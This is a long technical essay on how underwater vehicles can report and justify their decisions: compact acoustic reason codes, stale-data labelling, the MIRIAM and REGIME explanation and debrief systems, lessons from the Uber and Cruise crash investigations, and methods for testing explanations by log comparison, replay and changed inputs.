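In *Goby-Acomms version 2*, Schneider and Schmidt describe software for fitting messages into acoustic links. They give 32 bytes as a common maximum for one packet, of which a standard internet header would take up at least 20. Their software saves space by giving each field only the bits it needs. For example, a whole number from 0 to 31 takes 5 bits. The time of day takes 17 bits, and the receiver can work out the date if the message arrives within half a day.

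The following message is an invented example that uses the same principles.

| Field | Bits | What it can hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message type | 8 | 128 types | Reason for a change |
| Vehicle | 5 | 32 vehicles | Vehicle 3 |
| Time of decision | 17 | Seconds since midnight | 51,780, or 14:23:00 |
| New behaviour | 4 | 16 behaviours | GPS fix |
| Reason code | 8 | 256 reasons | 17, fix due before survey |
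| Objective | 6 | 64 objectives | Survey0 |
| Version of the code table | 4 | 16 versions | Version 2 |
| Source of the reason | 1 | Recorded or inferred | Recorded |
| Reading attached | 1 | Yes or no | Yes |
| Reading | 10 | 0 to 1,023 | Position error of 12 metres |

The total is 64 bits, or eight bytes. A template ashore could turn them into "At 14:23:00, vehicle 3 began a GPS fix because one was due before Survey0. Estimated position error: 12 metres." Sending that text directly would take more than 100 bytes.

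Minutes or more can pass between acoustic messages, according to Schneider and Schmidt, so each one should make sense on its own. Four of these eight-byte messages would fit in a 32-byte packet, so the vehicle could repeat the previous three decisions with the latest one. The operator could then recover a reason if an earlier packet had been lost. One acoustic modem also offers a 13-bit mini-packet, which has room for a reason code and a vehicle number but not the time.

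The vehicle and the software ashore need the same code table. *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a configuration file maps the names of data channels to whole numbers. If engineers updated the table on the vehicle but not ashore, code 17 could mean "fix due before survey" on the vehicle and "low battery" ashore. The operator would read a clear but wrong reason. The version field would let the software ashore detect the mismatch and leave the code untranslated.

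The source bit shows whether a reason was recorded or inferred. The autonomy software can record a reason by writing the reason's code in the same branch of the program that selects the behaviour. If a separate model on the vehicle picks the most likely code afterwards, the reason is still inferred. SeeByte could add recorded codes to Neptune because it owns the program. Researchers without access to the source code would have to keep inferring them.

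### Showing the age of an answer

In a sample exchange from *Keep Me in the Loop*, the operator asks MIRIAM when the mission will end, and it replies "58 minutes" within the same second. The time beside the reply shows when it appeared in the chat, not when the vehicle sent the data it is based on. Many of MIRIAM's other messages, such as "Auv1 is in transit", use the present tense, which makes old information look current.

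The software has to store the time of each measurement to show how old an answer is. The arrival time is not enough, because a message may have waited at a relay. *Disruption Tolerant Networks for Underwater Communications* (2019) describes messages with a 24-bit field for their lifetime in seconds, which can represent up to 194 days. Software can use the lifetime to determine when a message has expired, but the operator still needs the measurement time to distinguish a reading taken ten seconds ago from one taken ten minutes ago.

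Some readings stay useful longer than others. A battery level from three minutes ago is probably still close to the true value, but depth can change quickly. A vehicle climbing at half a metre per second rises from a depth of 16 metres to five in 22 seconds, so if it reports once a minute, the whole climb could happen between two reports. An operator who learned of the climb from a late message and asked why the vehicle was spiralling up would be asking about a manoeuvre that had already finished.

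A better reply would be "At 14:23 it was rising for a GPS fix. No report has arrived since." Confidence labels also need a time, because the evidence may justify high confidence about what the vehicle was doing at 14:23 but support no claim about 14:35. When an answer combines readings from different times, the interface should show the age of the oldest reading the answer depends on.

### Making "unknown" useful

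During the test with SeeTrack's makers, MIRIAM sometimes replied that it did not know. Robb and colleagues found that the parser did not cover the wording of those questions. An operator could easily have assumed that the vehicle had not sent the information. The reply should therefore explain why there is no answer, because the operator's next step depends on the reason.

| Why there is no answer | More useful reply | What the operator can do |
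|---|---|---|
| The parser has no rule for the wording | "Question not understood" | Rephrase it |
| No recent message has arrived | "Last report six minutes ago" | Wait, or request a status report |
| Several reasons fit the data | "GPS fix or move to transit depth" | Wait for a reading that separates them |
| The vehicle does not transmit the information | "Not available until recovery" | Decide without it and check the log later |

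Designers can prevent some of these gaps. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) argues that designers need to learn what users ask so that robots log the right data. For an AUV, designers also have to decide which of that data to transmit. In the SeeTrack test, one participant noticed that MIRIAM gave no information about the vehicle spiralling down to its survey altitude, and the researchers added that information to the data stream.

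An interface can also hide uncertainty by giving only one reason. In the spiralling study, one version of MIRIAM showed only the reason with the highest confidence and used the expert's order of preference to break ties. With two reasons at 50% each, the operator would see only "GPS fix (medium confidence)" and would not know that another reason was just as likely.

### Alerts and answers on request

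MIRIAM gives explanations only when the operator asks for them. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues justify this by observing that people do not constantly narrate their actions but can explain them when asked. MIRIAM does send other messages unprompted, including warnings about faults and low batteries. It pins critical alerts so they stay on screen as the conversation continues.

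Hastie and colleagues also list a change of objectives among the events that trigger a message. That should cover Neptune swapping two vehicles' survey areas. A vehicle that climbs to get a GPS fix keeps the same objective, so the operator would have to notice the climb and ask about it.

In the SeeTrack test, five of the 16 participants commented favourably on the notifications, while two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of the two liked the fault warnings but found some too wordy, and thought status updates came too often. The simulated mission ran at eight times normal speed, so updates eight minutes apart would have appeared every minute. The complaint about frequency might therefore disappear on a real mission with one vehicle but return with several. If three vehicles each changed behaviour every ten minutes, an operator would receive 144 announcements in eight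 hours.

Answering questions on request interrupts an operator less than sending alerts, but the operator can't ask about a change that nobody noticed. Alerts reveal such changes only if the designers anticipated them. As a compromise, the vehicle could send a reason code for every change of behaviour, and the software ashore could store most of the codes without displaying them. The software would raise an alert, with the reason, only when the vehicle left its rehearsed track or took on a different objective. If the operator asked about any other change, the answer would already be ashore.

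The software ashore should also raise an alert when an expected report is late, because a vehicle with a broken modem can't transmit a fault message.

### Language models in newer interfaces

Recent projects use language models where MIRIAM used hand-written rules and templates. These models can handle many more phrasings of a question, so they could fix the parser's main weakness, but they still need reliable data about the vehicle.

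*Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) describes a farm robot that can answer "What is your next action and why?" The system sends the question to GPT-4o along with the planning files and the policy, which tells the robot what to do in each situation. This gives the language model access to what determines the robot's actions, which MIRIAM lacked. The model could still misread the policy, but a farmer working beside the robot could at least check whether its next action matched the answer.

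Work on underwater vehicles has mostly focused on faults. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) divides diagnosis between two programs. One monitors telemetry and writes a structured description of any anomaly. The other discusses the description with the operator, consults outside sources and tries to find the cause. Once the operator accepts a diagnosis, the system saves it as an example for interpreting similar anomalies. This could gradually improve the descriptions, but if the operator accepted a wrong diagnosis, the mistake would carry over to later missions.

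Other designs combine questions with control. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a ship-hull inspection interface in which a language model interprets instructions and summarises feedback during and after the mission. The researchers tested its components in simulation. For space missions, *AI Space Cortex* (2025) puts live telemetry, the system's decision logic and manual overrides in one interface, so an operator can act on an explanation without switching programs. However, continuous telemetry would be hard to send over an acoustic link.

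In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) let the operator approve or edit each action that a language model proposes. They give the model facts from an ontology, such as the equipment a vehicle has and the capabilities a mission requires. They tested the system on a simulated vehicle, and the part that diagnoses faults still needs development.

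In one experiment, language models assessed whether three versions of the vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal parts that protect it from corrosion. One version could do both jobs, one could only inspect, and one could do neither. Each model assessed each version five times with the mission's requirements from the ontology and five times without them.

| Language model | Correct with the requirements | Correct without them |
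|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Llama3 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Ellis and colleagues see the results as support for using the ontology, citing the inspection-only vehicle. Without the requirements, the models often answered that this vehicle could do everything, although it had no arm for testing anodes. But Llama3 and Qwen2.5 became worse at recognising the fully equipped vehicle when given the requirements, which cancelled out their gains. With so few runs, the totals are only a rough guide, but they suggest that accurate facts in the prompt don't guarantee an accurate answer, and that designers need to test each model with the data it will receive.

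Celi and colleagues would limit language models to an advisory role for now. They are especially concerned that the models reason poorly about causes and time, a weakness that matters when messages arrive late and out of order. In their example, a vehicle's payload program restarts, its acoustic link deteriorates, and the sensor that measures its speed over the seabed intermittently loses contact with the bottom. To find the cause, the operator needs to know which problem came first. A language model that read the messages in order of arrival could easily identify the wrong cause, so the interface should give it the time each event happened on the vehicle.

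## Reconstructing decisions after a mission

Once the boat crew recovers the vehicle, an analyst can read the mission log instead of relying on the messages that got through. But a vehicle that records its position once a second for eight hours produces 28,800 positions, and they don't show where a survey began or why it stopped. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University have built two systems that turn logs like this into a debrief, a short account of the mission for the operator.

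### Glaykos

*Narrative monologue as a first step towards advanced mission debrief* (Johnson and Lane, 2011) presented Glaykos, which produces a narrated replay of a mission with graphics. Instead of ordering events only chronologically, as an ordinary replay does, Glaykos orders them partly by what led to what, so the narrator can mention a cause just before its effect even if they happened an hour apart. Its planner's logs already recorded changes in the software's beliefs, goals and intentions, so Glaykos could draw on reasons as well as movements.

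In *The Design and Implementation of a System for the Automatic Generation*, Johnson (2011) compared the Glaykos debriefs with a simpler chronological version and with an imitation of the tools then in use. Participants remembered the mission more accurately after the Glaykos version and needed less repetition. Better recall is useful in a debrief, but it does not show that the reasons given were correct.

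### REGIME

Real logs are messier than simulated ones and often don't include the reasons for a vehicle's decisions. REGIME ("report generation from metadata") works out what a vehicle did from the track it left. *A Prototype for AUV Post-mission Debrief Generation from Metadata* (Wang and Hastie, 2015) introduced it for REMUS vehicles, a widely used family of AUVs. *Talking Autonomous Vehicles* (Hastie, Liu and colleagues) describes a later version that also handles Neptune missions and can report while a mission is running. The MIRIAM project's *Related Publications* lists a 2016 demonstration of reporting both during and after missions, and a further paper in 2017.

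For a post-mission debrief, REGIME takes in the mission plan, the navigation data (position, heading and depth) and the log of events and faults. It looks for two main kinds of event in a mine-hunting mission. One is a survey, in which the vehicle travels up and down parallel rows as if mowing a lawn. The other is a revisit, in which it circles or criss-crosses a suspected mine to examine it closely. A classifier finds them in five layers:

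1. It labels each piece of the track as straight or turning.
2. It sorts these pieces into straight lines, U-turns and other turns.
3. It picks out survey rows and circles.
4. It groups the rows into surveys.
5. It identifies revisits and distinguishes two patterns, a traditional one and an octagonal spiral.

A mistake in the first layer could spread through the other four, so the designers made each later layer tolerate some wrong labels from the one before. The geometry is approximate because real rows are uneven and a navigation error can make the recorded position jump.

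### Matching events to the plan

REGIME then compares the detected events with the planned ones, using the Smith-Waterman algorithm. The algorithm comes from biology, where it finds similar stretches in two DNA or protein sequences. It fills in a grid with a row for each detected event and a column for each planned event. The score in row i and column j is

H(i, j) = max{ 0, H(i − 1, j − 1) + s(i, j), H(i − 1, j) − g, H(i, j − 1) − g }

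where s(i, j) is positive if the two events match and negative if they don't, and g is the penalty for skipping an event in either sequence. The best alignment ends at the highest score in the grid. The algorithm traces it backwards from there until the score falls to zero.

Suppose the plan is Survey A, a revisit to object 1, Survey B and a revisit to object 2. The classifier finds Survey A, a revisit to object 7, a revisit to object 1 and Survey B. With invented scores of +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch or a skip, the best alignment is as follows.

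| Planned | Detected | Score | Part of the debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey A | Survey A | +2 | Planned events completed |
| Nothing | Revisit to object 7 | −1 | Events outside the plan |
| Revisit to object 1 | Revisit to object 1 | +2 | Planned events completed |
| Survey B | Survey B | +2 | Planned events completed |
| Revisit to object 2 | Nothing | Outside the alignment | Abort, if the mission ended early |

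The total is 5. The vehicle made one extra revisit and missed one. Comparing the two lists position by position would give one match and three mismatches, totaling −1, and would make it look as if the vehicle did almost everything wrong after Survey A.

Separate report modules then generate the text from fixed rules. One describes the plan, one lists the planned events the vehicle completed, and one lists any extra events. If the mission ended early, another module searches the log for the reason and names the objective the vehicle was pursuing. Two more summarise important log messages and warn of likely errors in the sensor data.

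Two of Wang and Hastie's sample debriefs are short enough for an operator to read each in half a minute. One covers a successful mission with a survey and a revisit. It mentions some harmless thruster errors, a change of altitude from 2.5 to 3 metres, and jumps in the recorded position that may have left gaps in the survey data. The other covers a mission in which the vehicle carried out an unplanned survey and extra revisits to three objects, then aborted because of a time-out.

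Different users need different information after a mission. When Hastie and colleagues asked future users what they wanted, operations managers wanted a brief account of everything, maintenance crews wanted only what had gone wrong, and the people who process the data wanted to know whether it was valid. REGIME therefore lets users choose which information to include.

### How often REGIME recognises an event

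To test the classifier, people wrote down the true sequence of events in each mission by hand, and the researchers compared REGIME's sequence with theirs. The plan played no part in the score, which was

event accuracy = 1 − (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of events that REGIME mislabels, D the number it misses, I the number it reports that did not happen, and N the number in the handwritten list. If a mission has ten events, and REGIME mislabels one, misses one and adds one, its accuracy is 1 − 3/10, or 70%.

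| Missions | Number | Event accuracy | Missions with every event correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, REMUS software | 215 | 79.4% | 78.6% |
| Real, Neptune | 28 | 100% | 100% |
| Simulated, Neptune | 20 | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulated, Neptune, with exclusion zones | 27 | 94.6% | 84.0% |

The perfect score means little, because the researchers tuned the rules on those 28 missions. In the simulations, they varied the current, the seabed and the survey areas, but a simulator contains only the difficulties that someone thought to add. (No whole number of missions out of 27 gives 84.0%, so one of the figures in the last row must be wrong.)

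The result from the 215 real missions is the most informative, but it may be slightly too high. Wang and Hastie's prototype scored 74.3% on what appears to be the same set, so the researchers could have improved the rules with those missions in mind.

The two percentages in that row are also surprisingly close. If REGIME had an independent 79.4% chance of getting each event right, it would get every event right in only about half of missions with three events. Either most of the missions had a single event, or the errors were concentrated in about 46 missions. In the second case, most debriefs would be fully correct and a few would contain several mistakes, but the wording would not show which were which.

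Wang and Hastie also reported precision, the share of reported events that were real, and recall, the share of real events that REGIME reported.

| Event, 2015 prototype | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 95% | 85% |
| Revisit, traditional pattern | 93% | 61% |
| Revisit, octagonal spiral | 70% | 53% |

Hastie argues in *Challenges of Military Applications for Data-to-Text Generation* that a report on possible threats should favour recall, because leaving out a threat can be worse than including something irrelevant. With revisits, a false report can be worse than an omission. If a debrief omits a revisit, the team may waste time sending the vehicle back to an object it has already examined, but reporting a revisit that never happened may lead them to believe that a mine has been checked when it hasn't. The prototype's low recall would therefore worry a mine-hunting team less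 than its 70% precision on octagonal revisits, although some of the revisits it wrongly labelled octagonal may have been revisits of the other kind.

### Reporting before the mission is over

REGIME's in-mission mode uses the same plan and similar navigation data, but receives that data through the acoustic link. Its modules describe progress through the mission's objectives, progress on the current objective, manoeuvres such as moving to the next survey area, and any warnings from the vehicle.

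This mode does not use the Smith-Waterman step, because it has to recognise events as they happen. Suppose the vehicle in the example above has so far completed Survey A and the revisit to object 7. Nobody can yet tell whether it has dropped the revisit to object 1 or will do it next, but the full sequence shows which happened once the mission is over.

Hastie and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the in-mission mode. They predicted that it would be little worse than the post-mission mode, but they assumed continuous communication. Even if every message arrives, a vehicle that reports once a minute could complete a U-turn between reports, and without its turns, a survey is hard to tell from a wandering transit. The researchers left the problem of missing data for later work, so the 79.4% figure applies only to a complete log.

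### A recognised event is not yet a reason

In the sample debrief with the unplanned revisits, REGIME reports that the vehicle went to three extra objects and gives their positions, but it doesn't give a reason. The software might have classified three sonar contacts as possible mines, or someone might have added the objects before launch and never updated the saved plan. Either explanation would produce the same track, so even a perfect classifier could not distinguish them. An analyst would need the vehicle's goal at the time and the sonar contacts its software had registered.

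The same debrief does give a reason for the abort, because the vehicle's log contained one. REGIME copied the time-out from a log message but inferred the survey from the shape of a line. To the reader, "the mission was aborted due to a time-out" and "a survey was carried out" look equally certain. Some people who tried REGIME asked where its information came from. Hastie's position paper recommends leaving an evidence trail that shows how the software generated each piece of text. The trail could link the abort to its log entry and the survey to the section of track that the classifier used.

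### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators of lost AUVs lacked most of the evidence they needed. Two road crashes are better examples of post-mission analysis because investigators could examine the vehicle, its data and the crash site.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself with Uber's software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

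| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
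| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software normally predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. But each time the classification changed, it discarded the previous positions and treated the woman as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

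The record rules out some plausible explanations. For example, the radar detected her when the car was still about 100 metres away, so the sensors did not miss her. The record also shows that the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, suppressed braking for a full second, and sounded an alert with 0.2 seconds left.

The reason for making the car wait before braking is not in the data and had to come from Uber. The company told the NTSB that its experimental software could detect hazards that did not exist, and that it wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

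Because the driving data couldn't show why the operator had not done so, investigators used video from a camera facing into the cabin. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. What she was looking at was out of the camera's view, but the video showed her putting her phone there before the drive. The NTSB concluded that the phone had distracted her.

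The forward-facing camera's video could also have misled the investigators. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about 2 seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators visited the road at the same hour on the following days and found that people could see considerably better than the video suggested. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact.

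The classification record rests on Uber's data alone, a weakness that a visit to the road could not fix. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied the data summary and the playback that investigators used. They checked the car's movements against separate control modules made by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and the two sources agreed. But the test car switched off Volvo's driver assistance whenever Uber's software was in control, so there was no second record of what had been detected in the road. The findings embarrassed Uber, which makes it less likely that the company altered them in its favour.

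### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the taxi's data and found three errors (Carrier Management, 2024). The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. It treated the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over.

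*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timeline with one from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired. The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and began moving again at 1.83 seconds. Cruise's remote assistants connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was pulling over. It made its final stop at 8.8 seconds.

The data show that the taxi stopped the second time because one of its wheels was slipping against the woman's legs, and the software responded to the loss of traction by slowing to a halt. Someone watching might have assumed that the taxi had finally detected her. Its cameras had recorded her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as belonging to a person.

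Other findings depended on evidence from outside the taxi. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors for their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The software misread the impact | Data from the taxi |
| The taxi stopped again because a wheel slipped | Data from the taxi |
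| Signs of the dragging were visible at the scene | Photographs and an interview with a contractor, who saw blood two or three car lengths behind the taxi |
| A remote assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet | Notes that a Cruise employee took when interviewing the assistant |
| Which video Cruise showed the state's motor vehicle department | Recollections and messages, because a forensic review was inconclusive |

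Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation of the Cruise accident reconstructed nearly every detail but could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw. By the time the lawyers learned that two remote assistants had relevant memories, Cruise had cut its workforce. One assistant declined an interview and the other did not reply. Cruise's incident database showed who had opened it but not who had looked at the photographs of the scene.

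The first few hours also show what can happen when people explain an accident from part of the record. Within minutes, the taxi had sent a 14-second video that showed the Nissan and the collision but not the dragging. Soon after midnight, Cruise's press staff drafted a statement saying that the taxi had stopped completely right after the impact. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. A full 45-second video had been available since 2:14, but staff received no notification until 6:28, when all the taxi's data had finished uploading. Telemetry from an AUV is also only part of the record. It can be accurate and still omit something that would change the explanation, so an account written before the vehicle is recovered should remain provisional.

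The public version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted, and the firm is known for working with defendants (Stanford CIS, 2024). Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. But in Koopman's timeline, taken from the same analysis, the taxi lost track of the pedestrian 2 seconds before hitting her and classified her only intermittently after that. Both statements can be true if the first refers to an earlier moment, but someone who read only the summary would get the wrong impression.

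### What analysts can do with more time

An operator watching a live mission has to take the data in the order they arrive. An analyst can line up several sources by time, although this often means correcting their clocks first. Take a logger that is exactly right when the vehicle dives and ten seconds fast when it surfaces 12 hours later, which is the rate of drift that Autosub2's team had to deal with. If the drift was steady, the error after t hours is

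10 × t / 12 seconds

An entry from six hours into the dive is therefore stamped five seconds late, and the analyst subtracts five seconds before comparing it with a sonar file. The analyst can check this correction using a sharp turn that appears in both records. If the turn still appears at different times, the drift was not steady.

Commercial software now does some of this work. Marine Technology News' *Greensea IQ Introduces Bayonet Insight Post-Mission Analysis Toolset* (2026) describes a product for military users of Greensea IQ's underwater vehicles and navigation systems. The software organizes telemetry, mission events, sonar and video in one workspace. Users can select a point on the vehicle's track, save the sonar and video from that moment together, and plot any telemetry channel. Greensea IQ claims that such outputs used to take hours to prepare with several tools. The announcement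 lists maps, contact reports and mission summaries, but no feature that explains why a vehicle chose an action. A user could see the sonar picture from the moment a vehicle turned, but would have to work out whether it had anything to do with the turn.

Analysts can also compare one mission with others. In Tempe, the car crashed on its second lap. On the first, about 23 minutes earlier, the operator had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. That makes it much less likely that an unusual event drew her eyes away just before the crash. An AUV team could make the same comparison after a vehicle turned back for no obvious reason. If it had turned back at the same depth on five earlier dives, over different parts of the seabed, the engineers should suspect the sonar or its settings before looking for an obstacle.

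This depends on having other missions to compare. Hastie notes that most military missions are classified, which limits what researchers can collect. A company with one vehicle and a few dozen dives may have only one example of the behaviour it wants to explain.

The third advantage is that an analyst can change the question. On the night of the San Francisco crash, Cruise's managers concentrated on who had hit the woman first, which the short video showed correctly. The Nissan's driver may have caused the accident, but knowing that doesn't help Cruise's engineers fix the taxi. After learning about the dragging, engineers needed to know why the taxi had moved again. Koopman asked whether it could have avoided hitting her, and found that it could have if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

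An operator can also ask follow-up questions during a mission, but only about data that have reached shore, and with less and less time to decide. After recovery, a question about a strange turn can lead to one about the sonar, then to one about the vehicle's angle in the water, and finally to how someone loaded its ballast.

AUV analysts lack some evidence that road investigators have. No bystander saw or photographed the scene, and analysts can't go back at the same hour to test how far the sonar would have reached in the same water. They have to rely on the vehicle's log for what witnesses would have reported as well as for the driving data. Evidence from the operator's side is easier to preserve. A team can save the chat, the map display and the message arrival times, and can write down the same day what the operator remembers.

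### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Analysts who review a mission know how it ended, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A log can strengthen this bias because an analyst who searches a long record for warnings will usually find some.

In San Francisco, 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, its predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider that possibility. The value of this pattern as a warning, which seems obvious in hindsight, depends on how often it also appears when no collision follows. In a busy city, predicted paths may cross thousands of times for every collision. If so, an emergency stop each time would be intolerable, although slowing down slightly might still be worthwhile. An analyst would have to search ordinary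 trips to learn how common the pattern is, and companies rarely investigate trips that ended well.

This objection applies less to Koopman's finding about the last 0.78 seconds. The woman was already in the taxi's lane by then, so braking required no prediction about the Nissan.

People defending a system can make the opposite mistake. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A large enough fleet can be expected to have unlikely accidents, even if nobody can predict which ones.

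As a precaution, a team reviewing an AUV mission could give the record to an engineer who doesn't know how the mission ended, pause it at the moment of the decision and ask what the vehicle should do next. To judge the vehicle's choice, the engineer should see the readings its software had on board, including any that later proved wrong, but only what had reached the control room when judging the operator's choice.

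This matters particularly for aborts. Because losing a vehicle costs far more than abandoning a survey, most of a sensible operator's aborts will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who reviewed them one at a time, knowing the outcomes, would see most as mistakes and might well train the operator to wait longer.

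## Testing whether an explanation is true

Suppose an operator reads this answer in a chat window or a debrief: "Vehicle 3 turned back at 14:23 because an obstacle was 85 metres ahead. With a clear path it would have continued its survey. Turning back was the safe choice, and the vehicle will now try again further to one side." The answer makes five claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

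| Claim | What would establish it | From telemetry | From the mission log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened: it turned back at 14:23 | Position and heading over time | Yes, if enough reports arrive | Yes, apart from navigation errors |
| What produced it: the 100-metre rule and an echo at 85 metres | The rule that ran and the reading it used | Only if the vehicle sends a recorded reason | Yes, if the software logged both |
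| What would have changed it: a clear path | A rerun of the decision without the echo | No | Not alone, but it can supply the inputs for a rerun |
| Whether it was right: turning back was safe | What was really ahead, and how much risk the owner accepts | No | No, although it may hold useful sonar evidence |
| What comes next: another attempt to one side | The vehicle's rules and the conditions it will meet | In part, from the current plan | Only afterwards, when it shows what the vehicle did |

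Under Autosub2's rules, an answer can correctly identify what triggered a decision but be wrong about what would have changed it. If an iceberg came within the limit just as the water became too shallow, the iceberg's echo could have triggered the turn, but the vehicle would have turned back without it because of the shallow water.

No record can settle whether the decision was right, because that depends partly on what the owner stands to lose. A university might be glad that its only vehicle turned back from a shoal of fish, while a navy clearing a harbour in a hurry might not. Engineers can test the other four claims.

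### Comparing the answer with the log

The easiest test is to check each statement against the log, which can disprove a cause more easily than confirm one. If the vehicle turned at 14:23:04 and the first echo under 100 metres came at 14:23:06, the obstacle was not the reason, provided both times come from the same clock. If the echo came first, the obstacle may have been the reason, but so may anything else that happened before the turn.

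Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) to pass messages between their programs, and messages from different programs can arrive out of order. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (2024) describes a monitor that restores the order while the robot is running. It timestamps each message, waits until it holds at least one from every channel, and then releases the earliest. The monitor can get stuck if one channel carries no messages until a message from another is delivered. After the vehicle is recovered, an analyst can sort the whole log, but only if it records when each program sent its message.

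If an explanation came from the log, its agreement with the log is little evidence that it is true. REGIME copied the reason for an abort from a log message, so comparing its debrief with that message would test only whether it copied correctly. It is better to compare the explanation with a separate record, such as a ship's own measurement of the vehicle's position. Investigators did this in Tempe when they compared Uber's data on the car's movements with Volvo's.

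### Replaying the decision

In a replay, an engineer loads the software version and settings that the vehicle used, restores the program's internal state from just before the decision, and feeds in the recorded inputs at the recorded times. If the software again issues the command to turn back, the record contains enough to produce the decision. If it continues the survey, the record is missing something that affected the decision, such as a fact the program stored earlier in the dive.

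Random choices limit what a replay can reproduce. If the log lacks the random number behind Autosub2's sideways offset, the engineer could run the replay a hundred times and see the vehicle pass to the left in about half the runs. That result would accurately describe how the software works, and there would be no further reason why the vehicle went left on this dive.

Less obviously, timing can make software behave unpredictably even when nobody has programmed a random choice. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) explains that programs using ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, can behave differently between runs or computers, even with the same inputs. According to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026), when several messages arrive at nearly the same moment, ROS 2 starts with whichever is ready first. Programs that run on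 timers also begin counting whenever they happen to start.

Suppose a vehicle checks for obstacles once a second, and a shoal of fish produces an echo inside the limit for only 0.6 seconds. The vehicle detects the echo only if a check happens during that time. If the replay's timer starts at a random point, the vehicle will turn back in 60% of runs and continue in 40%. An engineer who ran the replay once and saw the vehicle continue could easily conclude, wrongly, that the fish did not cause it to turn back during the mission.

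Huang and colleagues propose that every component read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. The vehicle would need to work this way during the mission. If engineers imposed the fixed times only on the replay, every replay would give the same result, but that result could differ from what happened at sea.

Recorded inputs also match only the track that the vehicle took. If the replayed software makes a different choice, the vehicle would soon be somewhere else, and a simulator would have to supply the echoes from there. If the simulator omits a second iceberg that was in the area, it will show the vehicle finishing its survey safely, even if the real vehicle might not have. Replay is therefore most reliable for the decision itself and less reliable the further the engineer traces its consequences.

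### Changing one input

A successful replay shows that the recorded inputs together were enough to produce the turn, but not which of them mattered. To test one input, the engineer changes it and runs the decision again. If the vehicle stays on its survey line when the echo's distance is changed from 85 to 150 metres, the turn depended on that distance.

A comparison makes the result more convincing. If the obstacle was the reason, the vehicle should still turn back in a replay with the battery level lowered from 62% to 60%. If it doesn't, either the battery matters too or the replay is unstable. Running the unchanged inputs several times would show which.

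The changed inputs also have to be consistent with each other. If the engineer edits the distance but leaves an iceberg in the sonar image, the software receives a combination it could never encounter at sea, and the engineer may learn nothing from its response about how it normally decides. In a vehicle with a simple echo sounder, changing a single number is easy, but when a neural network reads camera or sonar images, removing an obstacle requires editing the image realistically.

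These tests normally have to wait until the log is available, because a copy of the software ashore would have only the inputs received over the acoustic link.

### Predicting unseen behaviour

Someone who understands how a vehicle makes decisions should be able to predict some decisions they have not yet seen. An operator can test an explanation this way using only telemetry. If the vehicle is rising for a GPS fix, it should surface, stay there briefly and resume its transit. If it is still on the surface half an hour later, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete.

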